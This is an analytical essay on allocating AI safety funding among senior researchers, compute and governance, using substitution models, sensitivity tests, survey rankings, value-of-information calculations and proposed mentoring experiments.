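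There is some evidence that AI has acquired part of this skill. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models proposed experiments on eight AI research problems and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to get the same results (range 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

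But the problems were given in advance, so the test didn't measure who chooses better ones. The tasks also had clear, quick scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of them, its computing advantage roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Alignment researchers often lack a clear score too. The results are therefore stronger evidence that AI can design experiments well than that it can set a field's direction.

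Better experiment design could even make senior researchers scarcer. If all of K were computing and AI made it 2.3 times as productive, talent's lead per dollar in case one would grow from 2:1 to 4.6:1, because the field would have even more capacity per person deciding how to use it. In case two, money's 2:1 lead would not change.

### What the model leaves out

Giving governance a fixed value, whether or not technical research succeeds, is probably the most serious simplification. A law requiring safe systems achieves more if someone knows how to build them, and safety techniques do more good when companies have to use them.

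*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) allows for this by combining research with "influence", meaning control over how AI develops, in another CES function. When the two were set as perfect substitutes, nearly all of the model's optimal spending went to research, which was cheaper with the inputs used. When they were set as very poor substitutes, the optimal plan spent heavily on influence, because the field had much less of it. The inputs were guesses, and Cook had spent as little as five minutes on some of them.

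The same change to the three-option model can reverse the effect of low tractability. Let total safety depend on θE and G through a CES function, and suppose θ halves:

| How well research and governance substitute | Value of research relative to governance |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | Halves |
| Moderately (elasticity of 1) | Stays the same |
| Poorly (elasticity of ½) | Doubles |

The thresholds in the three-option model hold only if the benefit of governance doesn't depend on technical solutions. If governance can't do much without them, a lower θ makes technical solutions the scarcer input, and the next dollar should go towards them. The order of L and K stays the same in either case, because θ and the effect of governance both cancel when the two are compared.

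The ranking also applies only to small additions to spending. In case one, talent ranks first for about the next $3.30 spent on senior researchers, or 28% of the field's budget, after which a dollar yields the same either way. In case two, money ranks first for the next $4. These figures assume constant prices. If a large grant made employers bid against each other for the same few people, L would cost more and talent would lose its lead sooner.

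The ranking also leaves out time, because a static model gives early and late research the same value. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, so the best plan puts much of the lab's computing power into safety research near the start. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to early safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

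In Gan's model, safety research may also advance AI capabilities, a harm that the three-option model leaves out. This harm may differ between computing (K) and talent (L), so it wouldn't necessarily cancel out when the two are compared. In case one with θ = 0.5, computing and governance (G) both yield 0.04 per dollar. If computing also did 0.01 of harm per dollar by speeding up dangerous capabilities, it would rank below governance. In case two, computing yields 0.125 and talent yields 0.0625, so talent would rank first only if the harm from computing exceeded the harm from talent by more than 0.0625.

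L and K are also crude categories. K combines computing power with support staff, but a group may have plenty of one and none of the other. L treats all senior researchers as equal, but the argument about directions depends on a few people being much better at choosing them. The model has no separate input for junior researchers. A funder could add each of these as another input, but would then need to estimate how well it substitutes for the others. Even the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing at AI companies is still uncertain.

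## Testing published lists and models against changed assumptions

In the worked example, senior researchers rank above money only if the elasticity of substitution is below two-thirds, and nobody knows whether it is. Published priority lists depend on numbers that are just as uncertain. Readers can often use the published table and a calculator to find out which of these numbers affect the ranking.

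The simplest test is to change one assumption, leave the rest alone and recalculate the list. This is easy to follow, but it can't show what happens when two assumptions are wrong together.

A threshold test finds the value of an assumption at which two items swap places in the ranking, such as the two-thirds above. It can shorten an argument, because people who disagree about the exact value may still agree on whether it is above or below the threshold.

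An analyst can vary all the assumptions at once with a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each uncertain number from a chosen range, ranks the items, and repeats this thousands of times, counting how often each item comes first. In the three-option model, if the two cases are equally likely and the tractability factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, money ranks first in 42% of draws, senior researchers in 37.5% and governance in 20.5%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges. If the factor's range were 0 to 2, governance would come first half as often.

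### Stated weights and real influence

Many lists combine several scores using weights, and readers naturally take a weight of 20% to mean that the score decides a fifth of the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show that this is often wrong. They imagine a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one-third for each. If publication scores have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variance in the final ratings, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for these two, but its own general formula gives 11%.)

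Giving all three scores equal variance doesn't fully solve the problem, because the scores may be correlated. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each is associated with 66% of the variance, and publications with 23%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the scores overlap. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for a third as much as teaching, even though the weights are equal.

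To measure influence, Paruolo and colleagues use the correlation ratio:

S = variance of the average final score at each value of x / total variance of the final score

S is the share of the final score's variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone had the same value of x. If the final score has a straight-line relationship with x, S is the squared correlation between them.

An indicator's weight can differ greatly from its influence. In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only 9% of the total influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, which scores countries on health, education and income, the weights of the four indicators ranged from 11% to 33%, but each had about the same influence because countries that did well on one tended to do well on all. Paruolo and colleagues consider the weights in such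 cases little more than cosmetic.

In the 2025 expert survey, O'Brien and colleagues calculated the final score by multiplying average importance by average tractability, which appears to treat the two equally. The table shows the same measure for this survey, the squared correlation of each factor with the final score, calculated from the published averages.

| Areas included | Spread of importance (standard deviation) | Spread of tractability | Influence of importance | Influence of tractability |
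|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 scored areas | 0.66 | 0.49 | 79% | 71% |
| The 40 areas with importance of at least 4 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 36% | 79% |

Across the whole list, importance and tractability have similar influence on the ranking. Among the 40 areas that respondents thought important, tractability mostly determines the order, because the importance ratings are so close together. This is partly because removing the less important areas leaves less variation in importance. But funders do much the same thing when they discard the unimportant areas and then choose among the rest by score. They may believe they are weighting both questions equally when they are mostly selecting for quick progress with $10 million. Any talent shortage that lowered the tractability ratings then affects the order too.

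### How firm is the survey's order?

The ranking of access control, which limits who and what can reach a model's weights, shows how much tractability matters. Access control and tests for deception and scheming have the same importance rating, 4.75. When importance is multiplied by tractability, access control scores 13.06 and ranks 44th, while deception tests score 20.19 and rank third.

No change of weights could put access control ahead of deception tests, because respondents rated the two equally important and deception tests more tractable. Access control could overtake the area in 15th place, methods for controlling models that nobody fully trusts, which scored 4.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. But that would happen only if the formula raised importance to a power of more than about 2.5 before multiplying, and only someone who cared far more about importance than tractability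 would choose such a formula. Access control's low rank therefore depends little on the weights, but it does depend on the question respondents were asked, as shown below.

The order at the top is much less secure. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first with a score of 21.25, partly because all three people who rated its importance gave it 5 out of 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have scored 19.83 and come third, behind tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and tests for deception.

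Areas with more raters also have uncertain positions. Oversight of AI agents came fourth, with a score of 19.70 from nine raters who agreed unusually well. If they were a random sample of experts, the standard error would be about 1.4, and a true score within one standard error could rank anywhere from second to eighth. For detecting hidden abilities, which had 16 raters and came sixth, the same calculation gives a range from fifth to tenth. Publishing the top ten as an unranked group would be more accurate than numbering them.

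The published top 15 also doesn't match its stated rule. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as the areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of them, safety in interactions between AI agents (3.86) and how language models reason (3.50), averaged below 4 on tractability. The table actually lists the 15 areas with the highest scores. Applying the rule strictly also gives 15 areas, with the 16th and 19th on the list replacing those two. The difference matters most for research on how language models reason, because the same report lists it among the important areas that $10 million would not advance much. A funder could cite the report to support either a small grant now or a large programme later.

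Starting the rating scale at 1 has little effect on the ranking. It means that an area everyone thinks hopeless can still score 5 out of 25 if it is important enough. Subtracting 1 from every rating before multiplying removes this quirk, but the top five stay in the same order and access control only slips from 44th to 48th.

### If the question had offered more money

The $10 million figure in the tractability question matters more than the weights, because it puts work with large fixed costs at a disadvantage. Nobody has asked the same experts about $100 million. Suppose $100 million raised the tractability of six hard security areas by one point, roughly the difference between "neutral" and "agree", and left the other areas unchanged.

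| Security area | Published rank | Rank with one more point of tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 23 | 2 |
| Protecting model weights and keys | 31 | Joint 6 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 41 | Joint 10 |
| Access control | 44 | 14 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 52 | Joint 23 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself | 58 | Joint 32 |

Four of the six would enter the top 15. This test is deliberately favourable to the six, since more money would also help other areas, but the top areas have little room to rise because many already average 4.25 out of 5. A foundation with $10 million and a government with $1 billion should use different columns of the survey.

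### The Center for AI Safety's models of training programmes

Survey scores depend on a handful of averages, while cost-effectiveness models depend on many more assumptions but make the effect of each easier to see. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published models of programmes that draw students and professionals into safety research. The unit was a quality-adjusted research year, defined as a year of work done now, at peak productivity, by a research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

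For each participant, the model multiplies a weight for the person's role by their ability, then by a sum over their career:

Research years = role × ability × sum over time of (hours × relevance of topic × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI)

A programme's benefit is the difference between this total with the programme and without it. Some of the results were:

| Option | Cost | Research years gained | Gained per $1 million |
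|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a very able scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at a major conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at a major conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

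The modellers described these figures as a starting point for discussion. They used a 20% discount rate, meaning that research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed. A year of research today was therefore worth about six years of research done eight years later, roughly when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD. If research instead gains 20% in value each year, perhaps because future models will be better to study, only 0.23 of a year of research then would match a year today. The modellers' tests show that switching between these assumptions can change the order of student and professional programmes. Among the student programmes, stipends do best at very low discount rates and the university group does best at very high ones, because it includes PhD students who will start research sooner.

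The relevance of a topic matters even more. The model gave some topics a relevance of zero and others 10 or 100 times that of adversarial robustness. The modellers found that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold. They got their estimates by asking the people who ran the programmes, and admitted that this was not a robust method. They suggested comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who hadn't taken part.

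The model assumes that the scientist in the table has ten times the ability of an average machine-learning researcher. If the figure were a little over 20, paying the scientist would yield more per dollar than undergraduate stipends. The choice between training students and funding an established researcher therefore depends on how much researchers differ in ability.

Later estimates have similar weaknesses. An evaluation of AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, put the cost of each additional researcher at $12,000 to $30,000. If each researcher costs $30,000 and contributes ten quality-adjusted years, the camp would produce 333 research years per $1 million, about the same as the stipends. But at the Center for AI Safety's discount rate, even an endless career of average work on an average topic is worth only about 4.5 quality-adjusted years. Reaching ten therefore requires researchers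 or topics well above average, or a lower discount rate.

*Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* compares general alignment research with work on aligning AI to the interests of animals. By default, the second problem is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve, and money spent on it may generate 1 to 10 times as much later spending. Both ranges come from intuition, and together they allow a hundredfold difference between the least and most favourable combinations. Random draws from these ranges can show how uncertain the modeller is, but they can't make the ranges better informed.

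### How much should a country spend?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used all three tests on one model. A typical American divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk that AI kills everyone. If total spending is x, the remaining risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α governs how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and half of it is removable. Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. With a life valued at $10 million and no weight on future generations, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

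| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

The nearest thing in the model to tractability is the effectiveness of spending. Recommended spending falls if effectiveness is either lower or higher than in the baseline. When money achieves little, less of it is worth spending, and when it achieves a lot, a smaller sum is enough to do most of what is needed. Solving the equation for values in between shows that recommended spending peaks very close to the baseline, so almost any change in effectiveness alone lowers it. Two people could therefore both recommend spending 12%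 of GDP while disagreeing about whether the problem is hard or easy.

Jones also derived a threshold below which the best amount is zero. To a rough approximation, spending is worthwhile only if:

effectiveness × years × value of the removable risk > 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and the last term is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove that risk. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Under the exact condition, the threshold for effectiveness is about 15%. At 20%, the value in the table not far above that threshold, the best level of spending is still 7.2% of GDP.

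No row of the table comes close to zero, but the best amount to spend was zero in 33.1% of 10 million random draws, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and the removable share anywhere from 0% to 100%. Average spending across all the draws was 8.1% of GDP. Changing one assumption at a time cannot show the effect of changing both. Halving the risk leaves spending at 8.3%, and cutting the removable share to 20% leaves it at 5.9%, but making both changes reduces it to zero.

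The results here also depend on the assumed ranges. When Jones allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, average spending rose to 20.7% and the share of draws with no spending fell to 12.8%. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article from Stanford's business school, that it wasn't possible to say exactly what the right number was. The model supports a large increase in spending more strongly than it supports any particular percentage.

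It is also of little use in deciding what to fund. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion, more than 150 times what AI safety funders expect to give worldwide in 2026. Jones combines every reason spending might be ineffective into one parameter, so a low value could mean either a hard problem or a shortage of people to hire.

### Errors that no change of numbers will find

All these tests use only the items and formulas already written down, so no number of random draws can rank a missing item first. The survey's unscored areas include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, which has become a much more pressing subject since, and everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Respondents suggested 16 additional research directions, and the survey deliberately left out governance. The Center for AI Safety's unit has a similar gap, since it assigns no value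 to the work of politicians or lobbyists.

Bias that all the raters share is just as hard to see. Suppose specialists in deception tests all rated their area half a point too high on both questions. Correcting for this would move it from third to joint 20th. Leaving out one rater at a time wouldn't expose the bias, since the remaining raters would share it. The standard errors above don't allow for it either, because they are calculated as if each rater's mistakes were independent of the others'. Researchers could ask specialists in neighbouring fields to rate the same areas, or check later whether areas that received about $10 million made the progress respondents predicted.

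Testing a wider range of values won't fix some faulty inputs. A reader of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* doubted that a forecast it cites for the arrival of human-level AI had ever existed. An analyst could test dates ten years either side of such a forecast without learning whether the forecast was real. Commenters on the same essay also discussed the chance that safety work has done harm. If a model allows only positive benefits, no simulation run can show a career doing harm.

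Checking whether a result is plausible sometimes reveals problems that formal tests miss. One reader worked out from the Center for AI Safety's code that its conference social was expected to produce about half a quality-adjusted research year per attendee. That seemed high for one evening, and it suggested that the estimate of how much the event changed people's research needed better evidence.

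A model can also leave out the constraint that matters most. The Center for AI Safety tested its student programmes by raising and lowering graduates' chances of a research job by about a third, and the results barely changed. But in the model, each student's chance stays the same however many others are trained. In a field short of supervisors, extra graduates compete for the same posts. If that halved the number who became researchers, the undergraduate stipends would fall from 340 research years per $1 million to about 170, level with paying the very able scientist. If the scientist could also supervise juniors, and so create openings, paying the scientist would produce more research years than the stipends. Someone would find this reversal only if they suspected that supervision was scarce and added that limit to the model.

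## Deciding what to do when the binding constraint is uncertain

Funders usually have to spend money before anyone knows which constraint binds. Suppose the funder in the worked example has narrowed the possibilities to three states. In state A, research is tractable, but senior researchers and the things money buys quickly, such as computing power, are poor substitutes for each other. State B is the same, except that research is one-fifth as tractable. In state C, research is tractable and money substitutes for senior researchers more easily. The table shows how much good one more dollar does in each state, using the values from that example.

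| State | Probability | Talent | Money | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: poor substitutes, tractable | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| B: poor substitutes, less tractable | 0.3 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.04 |
| C: easier substitution, tractable | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Weighting each value by its probability gives the averages:

Talent: 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.032 + 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.1111

Money: 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.016 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1118

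Governance averages 0.04. Money leads talent by less than 1%, and shifting half a percentage point of probability from C to A would put talent first. The choice still matters despite the near tie, because money does half as much good as talent in A and twice as much in C, so either choice has a good chance of being badly wrong.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision would be, on average, if someone resolved an uncertainty first. It equals the average payoff of the best choice for each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer, minus the expected payoff of the best choice made without the answer.

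If the funder learns that C holds, it chooses money. If it learns that C doesn't hold, only A and B remain, and it chooses talent:

Learning whether C holds: 0.3 × 0.25 + (0.4 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.032) − 0.1118 = 0.0368

If it learns that B holds, it chooses governance, and otherwise it stays with money:

Learning whether B holds: 0.3 × 0.04 + (0.4 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.25) − 0.1118 = 0.0072

The question about C is worth five times as much because its answer is more likely to change the decision, and the change would do more good. There is a 70% chance that C doesn't hold. Learning this would move the funder from money to talent, which does twice as much good in both remaining states. There is only a 30% chance that B holds, and moving to governance would then gain just 0.024 per dollar.

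A second funder thinks the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and has a governance option worth 0.08 in every state. Talent now leads with an average of 0.0925, followed by governance at 0.08 and money at 0.065. The calculations become:

Learning whether B holds: 0.5 × 0.08 + (0.4 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.125) − 0.0925 = 0.0240

Learning whether C holds: 0.1 × 0.25 + (0.4 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.032) − 0.0925 = 0.0125

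This funder should investigate tractability first. Neither change alone would have been enough to justify this. With only the new probabilities, learning about B would be worth 0.0040 and learning about C 0.0125. With only the better governance option, the values would be 0.0192 and 0.0368. Tractability is most worth investigating when research may well be intractable and the funder has a good alternative use for the money.

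These figures assume that the answer is certain to be right. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the value of knowing a quantity perfectly from the value of a particular study, which leaves some doubt. Suppose a study of whether C holds gives the right answer 80% of the time. It is worth 0.0219 to the first funder, about 60% of the value of certainty, but only 0.0020 to the second. For the second funder, the study is worth so little because C is so unlikely that more than two-thirds of the results indicating C would be wrong.

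Some uncertainties aren't worth resolving. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* considers a study of how much good is done per dollar by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The study would pay for itself only if the funding at stake were 7 trillion times the study's cost, because GiveDirectly would almost certainly rank below the alternatives whatever the study found.

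### Backing the best average or spreading the money

If the funder trusts its probabilities and each option's returns are constant, it should put everything into the option with the highest average return, because no mixture of options can have a higher average than the best one in it. An investor might still diversify for fear of ruin, but Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* points out that philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy, so donors can take bigger risks.

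Coefficient nevertheless spreads its money across causes, mainly because it doubts that a single scale can compare, say, animal suffering with human lives. That moral concern doesn't help with the choice between researchers and computing, which serve the same end, but its argument from diminishing returns does. An earlier version of that argument, Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification*, suggested that giving ten times as much within one area might do only twice as much good. A funder large enough to push down its own returns should therefore spread its money too.

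Spreading also makes sense for a funder that can't put credible probabilities on the states. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, compares two rules for this situation. One, maximin, chooses the option with the best worst case. In the table, that option is governance, which never yields less than 0.04 but has by far the lowest average.

Minimax regret instead means choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice in any state is smallest. Putting everything into talent risks a shortfall of 0.125 in C, and putting everything into money risks 0.08 in A. Giving 39% to talent and 61% to money limits the shortfall to 0.049 in every state. For the first funder, this split does almost as well on average as the better of the two options, because they nearly tie.

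The second funder would lose much more on average for the same protection. It has a better governance option, and minimax regret gives about a third of its budget to talent, 60% to money and the rest to governance. This lowers the average from 0.0925 to 0.075, mostly to guard against a state with a 10% chance. The rule doesn't take probabilities into account, so a funder with good grounds for doubting C shouldn't use it.

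*Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) found that the minimax regret criterion always leads to a split between an established policy and an uncertain new one, unless fixed costs are large or there are moral objections. Fixed costs matter in AI safety too, since half a research lead's salary may not be enough to hire one.

A split can also produce evidence. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a fatal disease with two possible treatments, only one of which works. Giving each treatment to half the patients guarantees that half survive, and doctors will then know how to treat anyone who falls ill later. In another example, a school district first offers a new summer programme to 32.5% of its pupils, then raises the share to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100% as results come in each year. A funder can do the same with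 talent and money if it measures what each produces.

### When to find out first

*Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a rule from research on adopting new technology. A decision-maker adopts the technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below a lower one, and gathers more information if the benefit is in between. The first funder has similar thresholds. If a perfect test of whether C holds would cost a tenth of its budget, and B keeps its 30% probability, the test is worth buying when the probability of C is between about 10% and 55%. The funder should back talent without testing if the probability is below that range, and money without testing if it is above.

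Waiting for the result also reduces the value of the spending. A perfect answer about C raises the first funder's average from 0.1118 to 0.1486, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay destroys less than about 25% of that value. With the test that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 16%. A funder who expects AI progress to leave much less time for safety research may lose more than that by waiting.

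The loss also depends on whether a delayed opportunity comes back. Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, consider a hypothetical drug that looks better than the standard treatment but might be worse. Two more years of research would save 435.5 years of healthy life by improving the choice of treatment for 5,000 future patients, while patients waiting for the drug would lose 127.4 years, so the research is worth the delay. But that loss is only 127.4 years if those patients can switch to the drug afterwards and lose nothing more. If the 900 patients who waited never got the drug, they would lose nearly 800 years, which is more than the research would save, so the regulator should approve the drug at once.

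Funders can often delay computing grants by a year, but they may not be able to delay policy work, because legislatures decide when laws pass. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late, partly because the first people to frame an issue influence everyone who takes it up later.

Many funders can act and learn at the same time. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a tutorial in health economics, distinguishes between approving a treatment while researchers collect more data and withholding approval until they finish. Withholding suits decisions that are hard to reverse or have large unrecoverable costs. By that reasoning, a funder could pay for mentors and computing this year while it runs a test, then redirect next year's money, but wait for the results before founding an institute.

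### Cheap tests

Funding extra mentors in some programmes would directly test whether C holds. Suppose 20 research programmes could each use another $200,000. The funder randomly picks ten to spend it on an experienced mentor or research manager, and the other ten spend it on computing and support staff. After 18 months, reviewers rate the research from all 20 without knowing how each programme spent the money. In states A and B, the mentor money should have added about twice as much as the money for computing and support staff, and in C about half as much.

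This experiment can't distinguish A from B, because low tractability shrinks both gains by the same proportion. To test for B, the funder could ask specialists which results the programmes should achieve within 18 months if the research is tractable, then check how many the programmes achieved.

The mentor test sacrifices the least expected good when the funder is most undecided. The $4 million still pays for useful inputs, and for the first funder an even split lowers the expected good by only 0.3%. The main extra cost is judging the results. A bigger worry is that the 20 programmes may differ so much that chance hides the effect. Running the test in several waves could help, and *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* (Kasy and Sautmann, 2021) offers a method for assigning treatments in each wave when the aim is to choose the best policy at the end.

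Economists have run a randomised trial of mentoring for women early in academic careers. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) found that after five years the first group mentored averaged 0.4 more major research grants and three more publications than the women who were not selected. The effects after three years were smaller. In a 2020 follow-up with the same title, Ginther, Currie and colleagues found that mentored women were more likely to have stayed in academia and to have tenure at a highly ranked institution. The trial suggests that a mentor test is feasible, but also that a disappointing result after 18 months would be weak evidence against mentoring.

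Existing records could provide faster evidence. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group. She proposes comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out, using application scores the programmes already hold and career histories that are mostly public. Individual cohorts are small, so programmes would need to pool their data. The comparison would also provide little evidence about the strongest participants, who were never near the cutoff and who may account for much of a programme's impact.

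In the discussion of the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued against a commenter's suggestion to assign places by lottery. He said that every cohort counts when time is short, that a programme's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that mentors, who are rarer than strong fellows, won't work with people they didn't choose. These are good reasons not to randomise fellows, but Thomas-Walters replied that studying past applicants would delay nobody. The mentor test also avoids most of the problem, since mentors would still choose their own fellows.

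Neither comparison shows whether an employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, as they make each hire, who else reached the final round and what they would have done without the person they hired. If most would have hired the runner-up with little loss, that type of role isn't short of talent.

### Why the right order differs between people

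A large funder has the most reason to pay for tests, because it can apply the results to more money. If the 80% accurate test of C cost $200,000, it would be worth buying only if the first funder had more than about $1.2 million to spend. *Prioritization when size matters* makes a similar argument for choosing what to investigate. If a funder will give in proportion to an option's value per dollar, it should rank options by v² + s², where v is the current estimate of that value and s is how much the estimate is likely to change with further study. An option with v = 2.5 and s = 2 scores 10.25, so it ranks above one with v = 3 and s = 0.5, which scores 9.25. A large funder should also adjust its final ranking for its own diminishing returns.

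A donor with $10,000 can't justify a $200,000 study, but they can use the results that larger funders publish. Their gift is also too small to noticeably lower an option's returns, so they can put the whole sum into one option, which Coefficient agrees can make sense for smaller donors. The best option may be one that a large funder can't support. For example, if a group that examines AI companies refuses money from AI wealth, an independent donor could reasonably rank it first, while a donor with Anthropic shares would leave it off the list.

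Training programmes have fewer options because they usually can't move their budgets into computing or lobbying. The tie between talent and money therefore matters less to them than whether to train more juniors or help experienced people become supervisors. If supervisors are scarce, a programme might put supervisor training first even when its donors would rank computing above any kind of training.

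Someone choosing a career is allocating their own work, and its value depends on what they are good at, so their ranking can differ from a funder's. A senior researcher costs $8 in the example, so filling a senior post is worth 8 × 0.1111, or 0.89, on the first funder's probabilities. If the same person could donate only $4 from another job, that would be worth 0.45, so research is twice as valuable for them, although the two options tie for the funder. Someone who could donate $12 should rank donating first, because it would be worth 1.34. A policy specialist whose work is worth $25 of ordinary governance spending should rank governance first, because their work would be worth 1.0, although governance is last on the funder's list.

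These values assume that nobody comparable would take the job. If the next candidate would do 90% as well, filling the senior post adds only about 0.09, and the $4 donation is worth five times as much. This matters more for junior posts with hundreds of applicants than for senior posts that employers struggle to fill. Applying is a quick way for people to test their own fit. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* estimates that the main form takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they choose.
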